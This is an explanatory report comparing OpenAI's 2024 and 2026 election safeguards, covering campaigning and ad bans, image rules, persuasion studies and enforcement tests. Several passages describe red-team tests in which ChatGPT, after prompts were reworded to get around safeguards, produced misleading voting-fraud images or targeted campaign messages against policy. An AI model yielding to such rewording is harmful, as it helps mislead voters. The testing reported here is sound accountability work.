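# How OpenAI's 2026 election safeguards compare with its 2024 election policies

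## The two plans and the growth of ChatGPT between them

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions, writes text and creates images. Voters can ask it where their polling place is, and people who want to mislead voters can ask it for help. OpenAI has published two plans for handling these uses in a big election year. The first, *How OpenAI is approaching 2024 worldwide elections* (OpenAI, 2024), came out on 15 January 2024, ten months before the US presidential election. The second, *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026), came out on 27 May 2026, ahead of the US midterms (the elections for Congress halfway through a president's term) and votes in other countries, including Brazil.

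### What OpenAI announced

Under the first of the 2024 plan's three headings, preventing abuse, OpenAI listed rules from its usage policies. It barred applications for political campaigning and lobbying because it did not yet know how well its tools could persuade people individually. It also barred chatbots that pose as real people, such as candidates, or as institutions, such as a local government. A third rule barred anything that discourages people from voting, such as giving the wrong date or claiming that a vote is meaningless. OpenAI added that DALL·E, its image generator at the time, declined requests for pictures of real people, including candidates.

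The second heading, transparency, was mostly about where images come from. OpenAI had begun attaching C2PA data, a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin, to images from DALL·E 3. It was also testing a classifier that estimates whether DALL·E made a given image. The third heading, access to voting information, essentially covered one measure, a link to CanIVote.org. Under an arrangement with the National Association of Secretaries of State, a body of US public officials, ChatGPT would direct people there if they asked where or how to vote.

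By the spring of 2026, the worries had grown. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) described AI pictures that viewers could hardly tell from real ones and autonomous software agents that might make deceptive campaigns far cheaper to run. In March, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had written to technology companies, listing measures he wanted them to take. Candidates, especially Republicans, were already using AI in their campaigns, according to Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026).

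OpenAI gave its 2026 plan five aims:

- **Voting information.** ChatGPT would show registration and polling details from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with state and local officials, and live vote counts from The Associated Press.
- **Cyber defence.** OpenAI offered tools for finding software flaws to the makers of voting systems.
- **Transparency about AI content.** SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google, joined the C2PA data on OpenAI's images.
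- **Combating misuse.** OpenAI restated its bans on election interference and on demobilization, which means discouraging or misleading people so that they do not vote. It also barred scaled campaign messaging, its term for mass-produced or automatically distributed content for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.
- **Political neutrality.** OpenAI would test its models for political bias.

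CyberScoop noted in *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* that OpenAI had announced the SynthID partnership a week earlier, but that the arrangement with The Associated Press was new.

With the later updates folded in, the two plans compare as follows.

| Subject | 2024 plan | 2026 plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning and political ads | No applications for campaigning or lobbying | No scaled campaign messaging; campaigns may use the tools for human-directed work; no political ads | Narrowed; ad ban new |
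| Fake candidates and scenes | No images of real people; no chatbots posing as candidates | Cartoon-style pictures in place of photorealistic ones for some election requests | Cartoon rule new; 2024 rules not restated |
| Marking AI-made images | C2PA data; detection tool for selected testers | C2PA data, SynthID watermark, public checking site in preview | Widened |
| Voting information | Links to official sites; pointers to news agencies for results | Voting details and live counts inside ChatGPT | Widened |
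| Political neutrality | No stated preferences or endorsements from ChatGPT | A separate aim, with a written principle and a bias test | Widened |
| Covert influence operations | Investigations, disruption and public reports | Investigations, account bans and public reports | Kept |
| Election security | Nothing | Security tools for voting-system makers and state election authorities | New |
| Legislation | Support for one US Senate bill | Support for a bill of the same name and for a second one | Widened |

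OpenAI did not mention images of real people or candidate chatbots in the 2026 plan, but its rules on them may still be in force in the usage policies or in the product. The entry "narrowed" refers only to the subject of the campaigning rule. In 2024 OpenAI addressed people who build applications on its technology, while the 2026 wording applies to anyone who uses its products to create or distribute the banned material.

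### Dates and updates

OpenAI added to both posts as the elections came closer.

- **15 January 2024:** OpenAI published the 2024 plan.
- **14 May 2024:** OpenAI gave researchers early access to its image-detection tool and joined the steering committee of C2PA. It also began to point voters in the European Parliament election to the parliament's own site, and endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act in the US Senate.
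- **31 October 2024:** OpenAI announced that from 5 November, election day, ChatGPT would tell people who asked about results to check news agencies or their election board.
- **8 November 2024:** OpenAI published its first counts of how often ChatGPT had shown these messages and how often it had rejected requests for pictures of leading politicians.
- **27 May 2026:** OpenAI published the 2026 plan.
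- **20 October 2026:** OpenAI reported that the Democracy Works and Associated Press features were live. It introduced image stylization, the practice of answering some election image requests with cartoons, and described free access to its cyber-defence models for voting-system makers and state election authorities.

Eight days after the post, on 28 October, Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* that the company had taken a further measure not included in the post, setting up a team to watch its products during the vote. The team, officially called the Election Operations Center, was to stay active until officials had counted all the votes, according to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026). The 2024 plan had a less formal forerunner, a "cross-functional effort" that drew on safety, legal, engineering and threat-intelligence staff.

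### A larger product with many more users

ChatGPT had fewer features in January 2024 than in 2026. It could write text, generate images with DALL·E 3, and let users build and share customised versions called GPTs. In slides from May 2024, now on the California Senate's website, OpenAI (2024) stated that it still had not publicly released Sora, its video generator, and that only researchers could use Voice Engine, its voice-cloning tool.

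OpenAI launched ChatGPT search for paying subscribers in October 2024, just before the election, and opened it to everyone in February 2025, according to Google's *AI has transformed the tech industry*. Free users with an account got it in December 2024 (Fortune, 2024). So on election day most people who asked ChatGPT about the vote did so without the new search function, and it was sensible to give them a link to an official site.

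By May 2026 search was a standard part of ChatGPT, and OpenAI relied on it for election answers outside the United States. The company also had Codex, a coding agent (software that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision), and sold advertising on ChatGPT, which is why only the second plan has a rule on political ads. OpenAI invited journalists to a workshop on covering the midterms, with agents and self-built apps on the programme. In its October update, OpenAI also listed video among the formats covered by the ban on scaled campaign messaging.

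The audience grew even faster than the list of products. In August 2024 OpenAI counted 200 million weekly users, and Fortune (2024) was still quoting that figure three days before the US election. The number had reached 300 million by December, according to Outlook Business' *ChatGPT Prompts Climbs to 2.5 Billion Daily Prompts*, so it was probably between the two on election day.

The closest user figure before the second plan is from February 2026, when OpenAI announced more than 900 million weekly users alongside a $110 billion funding round, as Search Engine Land reported. The company had hoped to reach a billion early in the year. It missed that goal and announced more than a billion active users only around 1 August, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

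ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users on the eve of the midterms, according to Adam Fry, who leads its consumer product. He gave the figure in an interview with the newsletter Big Technology, which ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) summarised on 3 November, and said ChatGPT had gained 200 million users in two months. But OpenAI had already announced 1.2 billion on 29 September, as the Russian news agency Prime reported in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), so most of the gain seems to date from August and September. Fry also said that users were making 1.5 billion images a week, and that the volume of search-like questions on ChatGPT was about a fifth of Google's.

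These are all worldwide figures from the company, so they are a poor measure of use by American voters. Outlook Business reported that in 2025 ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion prompts a day, of which only about 330 million came from the United States.

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 and published the results on 17 June. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 49% of adults used AI chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024, and that 24% used them every day. ChatGPT was the most used at 44%, followed by Google's Gemini at 24%. In Pew's earlier surveys, ChatGPT's share was 23% in February and March 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI published its first plan, and 34% in early 2025.

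Pew's earlier surveys asked whether people had *ever used* ChatGPT, but in 2026 Pew asked whether they *ever use* it, so the trend is inexact. Someone who tried it once in 2023 and then stopped would have said yes to the old question and probably no to the new one, so if anything the results understate the growth.

The share of American adults who had used ChatGPT did not quite double in two years, while OpenAI's count of weekly users worldwide grew from 200 million to more than 900 million in about eighteen months. Part of the gap must be growth abroad. Another part may be Americans who had tried the chatbot once and now use it every week, a change that would not show up in answers to a yes-or-no question.

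Pew did not ask about elections. The most relevant uses of chatbots it reported were searching for information (42% of adults), creating or editing images or videos (24%), and getting news (13%). ChatGPT use was more common among adults under 50 (57%) than among older adults (28%). States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a test of how chatbots answer voters' questions, cites these surveys together with a New York Times prediction that the midterms might be the first American elections in which voters used AI in meaningful numbers. That prediction seems fair, though people who searched with chatbots in February won't necessarily ask them about voting in November.

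### Four kinds of safeguard

Apart from the security tools and the support for legislation, nearly everything in the two plans is a usage policy, a trained refusal, a product feature or account enforcement. These four types of safeguard work at different moments and fail in different ways.

The ban on scaled campaign messaging is a written usage policy, which binds users much as a contract does but doesn't block anything by itself. ChatGPT may well produce text that the policy forbids people to request or send out. At least 39 congressional candidates reported paying for an OpenAI subscription in the 2026 cycle, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). Subscribing doesn't break the rules, since OpenAI lets campaigns draft briefings and translate documents, but the Post also described campaigns using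 AI to court voters despite the companies' limits.

In a trained refusal, the model itself turns down a request because developers trained it to, whether or not the user has read any policy. The 2024 refusals to make pictures of politicians could have been trained refusals, but OpenAI called them "guardrails", which can also mean a separate filter that screens the request or the finished image. Users cannot tell which one blocked their request. Both can miss a request in unfamiliar wording or block a harmless one.

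The link to CanIVote.org was a product feature, something OpenAI builds around the model. The live vote counts, the watermark and image stylization are also product features. With stylization, ChatGPT returns a cartoon instead of declining, though the user may have wanted something like a photograph. OpenAI made explicit in October 2026 that its policy still applies to these images, so using a cartoon to keep others from voting breaks the rules just as using a realistic fake does.

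Account enforcement happens after misuse has begun. Staff look for patterns of misuse, investigate, and restrict or close the accounts responsible. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described one such case, a group of accounts of Russian origin that promoted a supposed expert institute based in Israel. The investigation began with AI-generated posts on social media, so the material was already circulating when OpenAI closed the accounts.

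The distinction matters most when someone tests ChatGPT. If a researcher gets it to write fifty posts attacking a candidate, the test shows only that ChatGPT didn't refuse, not that OpenAI allows such posts or would leave open an account that sent out thousands of them.

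## The ban on political campaigning and advertising

OpenAI's rule against political campaigning is older than both plans, and the company has rewritten or redefined it four times since February 2023.

### How the wording changed

In February 2023, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) listed "Political campaigning or lobbying" among the banned uses, with no explanation.

That version lasted until March, when the New York Times asked what campaigns could do with the company's tools. OpenAI then revised the text to forbid "generating high volumes of campaign materials", according to Goldmacher's *A Campaign Aide Didn’t Write That Email. A.I. Did* (2023). Kim Malfacini, who helped write OpenAI's rules, told the Times that campaigns could use the tools for campaigning and that the company was only trying to stop "the scaled use". According to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political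 messaging despite OpenAI's policies*, OpenAI also barred material targeted at specific demographics, campaign chatbots, and products for advocacy or lobbying, with an exception for grassroots advocacy groups.

"Scaled" was hard to apply. In *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a developer asked on OpenAI's forum whether a firm that writes fundraising emails for dozens of campaigns could use the models, or only the campaigns themselves. The Washington Post's *AI could be used in the 2024 election from disinformation to ads* (2023) has the clearest examples from that year. A candidate could use ChatGPT to revise a stump speech, but not to write 100,000 different messages to 100,000 voters. Political groups could build a chatbot that encouraged people to vote, but not one that represented a candidate.

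OpenAI changed the text again on 10 January 2024, five days before it published the 2024 plan. Jesse McCrosky, a researcher working with Mozilla, quotes the new clause in Mozilla Foundation's *A simple experiment by Mozilla generated targeted campaign materials, despite OpenAI's prohibition* (2024). The clause dropped the phrase about high volumes and banned "engaging in political campaigning or lobbying" altogether, giving as its one example campaign material "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics".

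The 2024 plan mentioned only *applications*, but reporters understood a general ban, as in The Washington Post's *OpenAI won’t let politicians use its tech for campaigning, for now* (2024). The rule probably did not go that far, since a volunteer typing into an ordinary ChatGPT account was not obviously building an application. OpenAI also did not adopt one set of rules for all its products until 29 October 2025, and the January 2024 edition gave more "service-specific guidance", according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026).

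The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Usage policies* has a shorter clause that forbids "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities" and leaves out targeting and volume. On its face, this clause is as broad as the four-word ban of February 2023, and it now applies to everyone.

OpenAI kept those words in 2026 but linked "political campaigning" to a help article, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, which defines it as generating or distributing scaled campaign messaging. OpenAI's 2026 plan also uses the term "scaled campaign messaging". The messaging can be text, audio or images, and its advocacy can be direct or implied.

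The article's list of permitted uses covers most of a campaign's office work:

- internal memos, briefings, planning documents and event logistics
- summaries of research, polling and public records for internal use
- coding, cybersecurity, compliance and accessibility work
- drafting or editing a speech, script or talking points that a person will deliver
- brainstorming slogans that someone will deliver
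- data analysis for budgeting, operations, policy development and trends

The list of prohibited uses covers most ways of reaching a voter:

- campaign emails, texts, direct messages, robocalls and push notifications
- posts, comments and personalised ads
- individualised or segmented messages (different versions for different groups), even if a person reviews them before they go out
- deciding which voter, donor or audience should get which message
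- public-facing campaign chatbots and agents
- fake endorsements, testimonials and voter letters

Lobbying also remains banned, but the article does not define it. A trade association that wants help with a letter to a senator therefore has less guidance than a candidate does.

### Six campaign tasks under the 2024 and 2026 wording

In the table, the January 2024 clause is interpreted as covering ordinary ChatGPT users, which is how McCrosky read it. That would include a US House candidate with a small staff and a ChatGPT subscription.

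| Task | January 2024 wording | 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise polling in a memo for staff | Unclear | Allowed |
| Draft a stump speech for the candidate | Unclear | Allowed |
| Write one fundraising email for the whole mailing list | Unclear, probably forbidden | Forbidden, with some doubt about "scaled" |
| Write separate texts for mothers and for veterans, which a staff member checks | Forbidden | Forbidden |
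| Pick from the voter file who should get the childcare message | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| Put a chatbot on the campaign website to answer voters' questions | Forbidden | Forbidden |

It was unclear in 2024 whether OpenAI allowed the memo and the speech. Read literally, the ban on "engaging in political campaigning" ruled out both, because the phrase describes nearly everything a campaign does. But only months earlier OpenAI had accepted the use of its tools to help with speeches, and its 2024 plan objected only to applications for campaigning. A campaign manager would probably have gone ahead, even though a cautious lawyer would probably have advised against it.

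Fundraising emails are the hardest case to classify under the 2026 wording. "Campaign emails" come first on the list of prohibited uses, with no minimum number. Yet the definition depends on the word "scaled", and OpenAI advises campaigns to ask whether they are setting up a workflow that creates or adapts scaled messages or automates their distribution. One email to 50,000 people is a single text, but its large audience most likely makes it count as scaled. If "campaign emails" means all campaign emails, the list also includes a volunteer's email to one neighbour about a school board race, even though that email isn't scaled.

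Translation causes a similar problem. In its 2026 plan, OpenAI allows campaigns to use its tools for translation and "everyday writing". Turning an English leaflet into Spanish for 10,000 households is translation, but it also adapts a message for mass distribution.

It is hard to say where permitted analysis of the voter file ends. OpenAI allows trend analysis, such as finding that young parents in the district worry about childcare, but it doesn't allow asking ChatGPT to mark the 4,000 parents who should hear about the issue.

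Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, finds the rules arbitrary. In the 2026 Washington Post investigation that Slashdot excerpted, he objected that a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting it. The rules depend mostly on whether a person delivers the words or the text goes straight to voters, so "scaled" is a poor name for the distinction. OpenAI permits using ChatGPT to draft a speech that may reach millions on television, but lists writing a social media post among its prohibited uses, even though the post may reach only forty followers.

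OpenAI's 2026 rule is looser than the January 2024 clause for office work and speeches, but it is stricter and more explicit about messages to voters, because it rules out human review as an excuse and binds every user. The 2026 list is also stricter about emails and posts than Malfacini's 2023 explanation, which let campaigns use the tools for campaigning as long as they didn't do it in bulk. The rule is most fairly described as "clarified", since the ban on targeted messages and campaign chatbots dates from March 2023 and the main gain is that staff can now look up the rest.

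### What researchers have learned about persuasion

In 2024, OpenAI justified its campaigning rule by saying it did not yet know how well its tools worked for "personalized persuasion". In its 2026 help article, OpenAI instead says that limits give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. The 2026 justification doesn't depend on how persuasive the models are, and no experiment could prove or disprove it.

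In April 2025, between the two plans, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. OpenAI made the change in its Preparedness Framework, which describes how it checks new models for potentially catastrophic dangers. It would instead address persuasion through its terms of service, including the limits on campaigning and lobbying, and by monitoring how people used the models after release.

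Experts disagreed about OpenAI's decision to handle persuasion through usage rules instead of evaluating it before release. Oren Etzioni, who founded TrueMedia, a maker of tools against AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, thought usage rules were reasonable because persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and is a vaguer risk than help with a chemical attack, for example. Persuasion is hard to evaluate because its effect depends on who is talking to whom and about what. But outside researchers soon published large experiments on models from OpenAI and its competitors, and most of their methods would work just as well on an unreleased model.

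In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, or in the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. More than 2,000 people took part in the US experiment. According to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, about six minutes of conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a preference scale. This does not mean that 3.9% of them switched sides.

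Lin and colleagues concluded that the effects were larger than those researchers usually find for video advertisements. A further experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics, also produced a shift. When Lin and colleagues asked participants again more than a month later, roughly a third of the effect remained. A third of 3.9 points is a little over one point. If that carried over to votes, it would be small in most races but would decide a few.

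A much bigger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes AI persuasive. It compared 19 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, in more than 91,000 conversations with nearly 77,000 people about 707 political issues. According to the summary in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), each tenfold increase in a model's computing power raised its persuasive effect by about 1.6 percentage points.

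Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the instructions they gave the models, counted the factual claims in each conversation and rated their accuracy. Chatbots that listed facts were more persuasive than those that used other methods, such as telling good stories, but they were also prone to getting facts wrong, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Vargiu and Nai warn that even models instructed to be truthful can make more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-wing positions.

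*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders. In August 2025, participants either watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing for immigration or discussed the issue with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. All four chatbots were more persuasive than the video on that issue, and the pooled difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The comparison was uneven, however, because the chatbots could respond to objections and wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, several times what a person would normally say in a minute.

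*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a fairer comparison, because the AI and the humans both worked in written conversation. The AI was more persuasive than expert persuaders, including elite debaters. The researchers warn that a campaign with the best AI could beat a rival with a stronger case or more talented advocates.

OpenAI now knows more about the question it raised in 2024. Chatbots can persuade people about politics in conversation, by a few points. The evidence for *personalised* persuasion is much weaker. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared generic AI messages with messages customised to the recipient and with interactive ones. Neither was clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

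Real campaigns also have to get voters to talk to a chatbot. Nature Asia (2025) pointed out that participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that it is unclear whether the effects would appear in a real political environment. Adam Berinsky, a co-author of the study, calls getting voters into these conversations the "delivery problem" and said that "nobody has" solved it, in remarks quoted in MIT Political Science's *Adam Berinsky quoted in editorial by Thomas B. Edsall*. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that are trying, by experimenting with AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. A campaign that did this with OpenAI's models would break the 2026 rule.

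The evidence best supports the ban on public-facing campaign chatbots, because the experiments tested conversations. Research on persuasion gives little support to the ban on segmented emails and texts. A better argument for that ban is that AI lets a small team send far more messages than it could write itself.

Tech for Campaigns measured that saving in 2023, according to Axios' *AI turbocharges campaign fundraising* (2024). Between September and November, it sent 25 fundraising emails for four Virginia House campaigns, each in two versions, one written by people alone and one written with ChatGPT's help. The ChatGPT versions raised 4.4 times more money per hour of work. Because this is an hourly rate, the gain may come entirely from faster drafting rather than more persuasive emails. A person reviewed and edited every AI-aided email, but the 2026 list would still prohibit them as campaign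 emails.

### Tests of enforcement

In spring 2023, OpenAI stopped FiscalNote, a Washington firm, from promoting a political use of ChatGPT, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*. OpenAI also told Semafor that it was building a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of text that appeared related to campaigns or lobbying.

In The Washington Post's 2023 test, ChatGPT almost immediately wrote a requested message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump and a case to convince an urban voter in their 20s to choose Biden. The first promised economic growth and a safe environment for the women's families, and the second listed ten Biden policies, including student debt relief. Malfacini had told the paper in June that such messages broke the rules, but ChatGPT was still producing them more than two months later. She explained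 that OpenAI did not want its safeguards to accidentally block harmless material, such as a disease-prevention campaign or marketing for a small business.

McCrosky repeated the exercise for Mozilla on 15 January 2024, the day OpenAI published the 2024 plan. McCrosky used an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription and no special tricks, and took about five minutes to produce personalised campaign ads for a range of invented voters. Mozilla Foundation concluded that OpenAI had probably not trained or instructed the model to refuse such requests. If the 2024 clause covered only people who build applications, McCrosky's requests did not break it, but Malfacini had told the *Post* that very similar requests broke the 2023 version.

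OpenAI was firmer when campaigns built public tools. It suspended chatbots that posed as the presidential candidates Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., though Kennedy's returned on another company's model, according to the Social Science Research Council.

The *Post* tested ChatGPT again in 2026, in the investigation that Slashdot excerpted. In late July and early August, its reporters asked for fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and ChatGPT wrote several. When they repeated the prompt around the start of September, it declined and offered general fundraising language instead. On a single day, ChatGPT both agreed and declined to write an email soliciting donations to a named candidate.

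This is an improvement on 2023, when ChatGPT complied with the *Post*'s requests, but the size of the improvement is unclear. OpenAI may have changed something between August and September, or the reporters may have got a different answer by chance, as they did with the email. They would have needed to send each prompt many times and report how often ChatGPT refused to tell which. All three tests also asked for only a handful of messages, so they measure refusals but not whether OpenAI detects bulk use.

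Campaign finance filings give a rough idea of how campaigns use OpenAI's products outside the tests. Two of the 39 candidates with OpenAI subscriptions reported using them for advertising. Around 30 parties and political action committees also reported payments to OpenAI. The Republican National Committee spent the most, roughly $9,700. Consultants told the *Post* that the filings understate the use of AI for voter messages, and Wilson said that most people use it to write emails, ad copy and scripts.

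A survey by the American Association of Political Consultants gives a milder picture. It found that 57% of the consultants surveyed used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier. They used it mainly for internal tasks, many of which OpenAI now expressly allows. Both accounts can be true, and consultants also have a reason not to disclose other uses, because voters are less likely to trust messages they know AI produced.

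The *Post*'s sources expected campaigns to hand more AI-made material to super PACs, outside groups that can raise unlimited sums, as the election approached. This would keep the candidate's name off the account, but it would not make the material acceptable to OpenAI, because the rule applies to all users.

### The ban on political ads

ChatGPT began showing ads in 2026, and OpenAI published its first rules for them in March. *Ad policies* (2026) prohibits ads for or against political actors, elections, public policy or contested social issues. In its 2026 plan, OpenAI presented this as consistent with its rule on scaled campaign messaging, but the ad ban goes further. An environmental group cannot buy a ChatGPT ad supporting a carbon tax, even when no such tax is on the ballot, though it could use ChatGPT to write a leaflet supporting the tax as long as the leaflet did not amount to lobbying.

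OpenAI doesn't accept even neutral election notices as ads. It bars ads that encourage people to vote and all ads from government bodies, including public service announcements. A county election office therefore can't pay to remind ChatGPT users of the registration deadline.

OpenAI also aims to keep ordinary ads out of conversations in which a user asks ChatGPT for help with political persuasion, such as campaigning or mobilising voters. A passing mention of politics does not necessarily exclude ads, because the company considers whether politics is central to the conversation.

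To enforce the rules, OpenAI uses automated systems, including language models, to check the advertiser, the ad and the page it links to before the ad runs. Staff review some of the more serious or uncertain cases. This review should block an innocent-looking ad that links to a campaign's donation page. OpenAI continues to monitor ads after approving them, and users can report any that break the rules.

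The ad ban should be much easier to enforce than the campaigning rule. Advertisers have to identify themselves, and OpenAI sees each ad before the public does. But a request for a fundraising email may look like any other marketing request, and OpenAI usually can't see where the text goes afterwards.

OpenAI promised the ad ban only for "this cycle". The ban remains in the ad policies dated 20 November 2026, more than two weeks after the midterms, with the qualification that political ads are "currently disallowed".

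## Fake candidates and fake election scenes in chatbots, images and video

The campaigning rules apply even to true messages that a campaign signs with its own name. OpenAI has separate rules for fakes, such as chatbots that speak as a candidate, pictures of politicians doing things they never did, and pictures of made-up election fraud. In 2024 the company tried not to make any pictures of politicians. By late 2026 it allowed many of them, and its newest safeguard covered fake scenes of voting instead.

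### Chatbots that pose as candidates

In 2024, OpenAI banned chatbots that pose as candidates or local governments, arguing that people want to know they are dealing with a real person, business or government. A chatbot posing as a county election office might well do more harm than one posing as a candidate, since few voters would think to doubt the polling hours it gave.

OpenAI enforced the rule within days. The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that OpenAI had suspended the account of Delphi, a start-up that built a chatbot of Dean Phillips, the Minnesota congressman running against President Biden for the Democratic nomination. A super PAC that supported Phillips had commissioned the bot, which talked to voters as if it were him. The bot told users at the start that it was an AI tool and not the real Phillips, so it probably fooled very few people. But OpenAI objected to the campaigning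 as well as the impersonation, and the disclaimer addressed only the impersonation.

OpenAI left candidate chatbots out of its 2026 plan, but still bans them. Its usage policies that took effect on 20 November 2026 prohibit "impersonation" in a list that also includes fraud, scams and spam. This rule applies to every user, whereas the 2024 rule addressed people who build chatbots. It is also vaguer, because OpenAI no longer mentions candidates or local governments.

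OpenAI's rules also bar candidates from running official AI doubles of themselves, as they barred Phillips's supporters from running one of him. A candidate's consent would presumably keep the double from breaking the rule against impersonation, but the separate ban on public-facing campaign chatbots would still apply.

### Refusing to draw politicians

For images, OpenAI relied on DALL·E's refusal to depict real people for any purpose. After the election, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests, or about 8,000 a day, for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before election day.

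The figure shows that the safeguard was working and that many people triggered it, but not how many deceptive pictures it prevented. OpenAI counted requests, so a user who tried ten wordings could have added ten to the total. It also gave no breakdown by purpose, so a request to put Trump on a birthday card counted the same as a request for a fake arrest photo.

The bigger problem is that OpenAI published no estimate of how many pictures of the five politicians got past the filter, so readers can't judge how well it worked. OpenAI could have announced the same number of refusals whether ChatGPT had let through 1,000 such pictures, which would make the filter very good, or another 250,000, which would make it poor.

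The count also covers only five national figures, so it would not include a fake picture of a House candidate or a county clerk, or a realistic picture of ballots in a bin.

### What a test of 40 prompts found in 2024

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse and disinformation, wrote 40 test prompts for pictures about the US presidential election (CCDH, 2024). Half were for pictures of Biden or Trump in a compromising situation, such as in hospital or in a jail cell, and half were for scenes of election fraud or voter intimidation.

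Researchers tried each prompt on four image generators, for a total of 160 test runs. They first entered the plain request. Then they spent a day learning common techniques for getting around safeguards, using unrelated prompts, and reworded the request for a second round. A run counted as a failure if either version produced an image that matched the request and at least two of three researchers found the image both realistic and potentially misleading.

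The generators failed in 41% of runs. CCDH published most of the percentages below, and the rest follow from its totals.

| Tool | All 40 prompts | 20 candidate prompts | 20 voting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | 28% | 0% | 55% |
| DreamStudio | 35% | 30% | 40% |
| Microsoft Image Creator | 38% | 0% | 75% |
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |

ChatGPT had the best overall result and blocked every picture of a candidate, but it produced misleading voting scenes for 11 of the 20 prompts. All 11 came from reworded requests. In the first round, before any rewording, ChatGPT made only two images, and neither looked like a photograph.

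One would expect this pattern from a filter that looks for real people. Software can search for a name like "Trump", but whether a picture of men standing near a queue outside a school is harmless or intimidating depends on what the viewer believes is going on. CCDH quotes a written OpenAI rule that mentioned ballot boxes and protests, so the voting scenes broke the company's policy, but the generator didn't enforce that part very well.

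DreamStudio rarely refused a prompt, and its failure rate was fairly low only because many of its pictures had visible errors. CCDH's score therefore depends on both how often a tool refuses and how realistic its images are, so a company that improves its image generator without changing its safeguards will do worse on this kind of test.

AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* concluded, after the organisation's own experiment, that the measures OpenAI and other companies had announced fell far short of what was needed. Blocking a politician's name in one product also did little to prevent misleading images from others. In a second test, CCDH's *Fake Image Factories II* (2024), Midjourney still made misleading pictures of Biden and Trump in half of the attempts, after pledging to block them.

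### OpenAI allows public figures in 2025

OpenAI dropped the general refusal on 25 March 2025, when it replaced DALL·E in ChatGPT with an image generator built into its GPT-4o model. The new generator could produce photorealistic pictures, edit uploaded photographs, and write legible text.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the new image generator's risks and safeguards, describes a looser rule on public figures than the one for DALL·E. OpenAI had used technical measures meant to prevent DALL·E from generating any image of a public figure. With the new generator, it was "not blocking the capability to generate adult public figures", though adults could opt out of being depicted by ChatGPT. It would still try to block photorealistic images of public figures under 18, along with sexual, hateful and certain violent images and instructions for illegal activity. OpenAI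 expected the change to benefit education, history, satire and political speech.

The rule that OpenAI presented in January 2024 as a protection for elections ended less than five months after that year's US vote. In *Introducing 4o image generation*, the software developer Simon Willison called the new policy much more permissive than DALL·E's.

In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained that OpenAI did not want to decide who was important enough to deserve protection, so it let people add themselves to an opt-out list. That is reasonable for film stars, whose agents can handle the request. It suits elections less well, because a candidate has to know about the form and fill it in before anyone makes a fake. Within weeks of the launch, UTS (2025), an Australian university, remarked that the country's politicians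 had apparently either decided against opting out or not heard that they could.

OpenAI's test results also show that stricter refusals block more legitimate requests. Outside testers tried to provoke the new image generator into breaking the rules, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. Filters on the request and on the finished picture kept the output within the rules 95.5% of the time. When the chat model could refuse as well, the figure rose to 97.1%, but the share of legitimate requests that ChatGPT fulfilled fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. These numbers cover all kinds of forbidden images, and OpenAI gave no separate result for politics.

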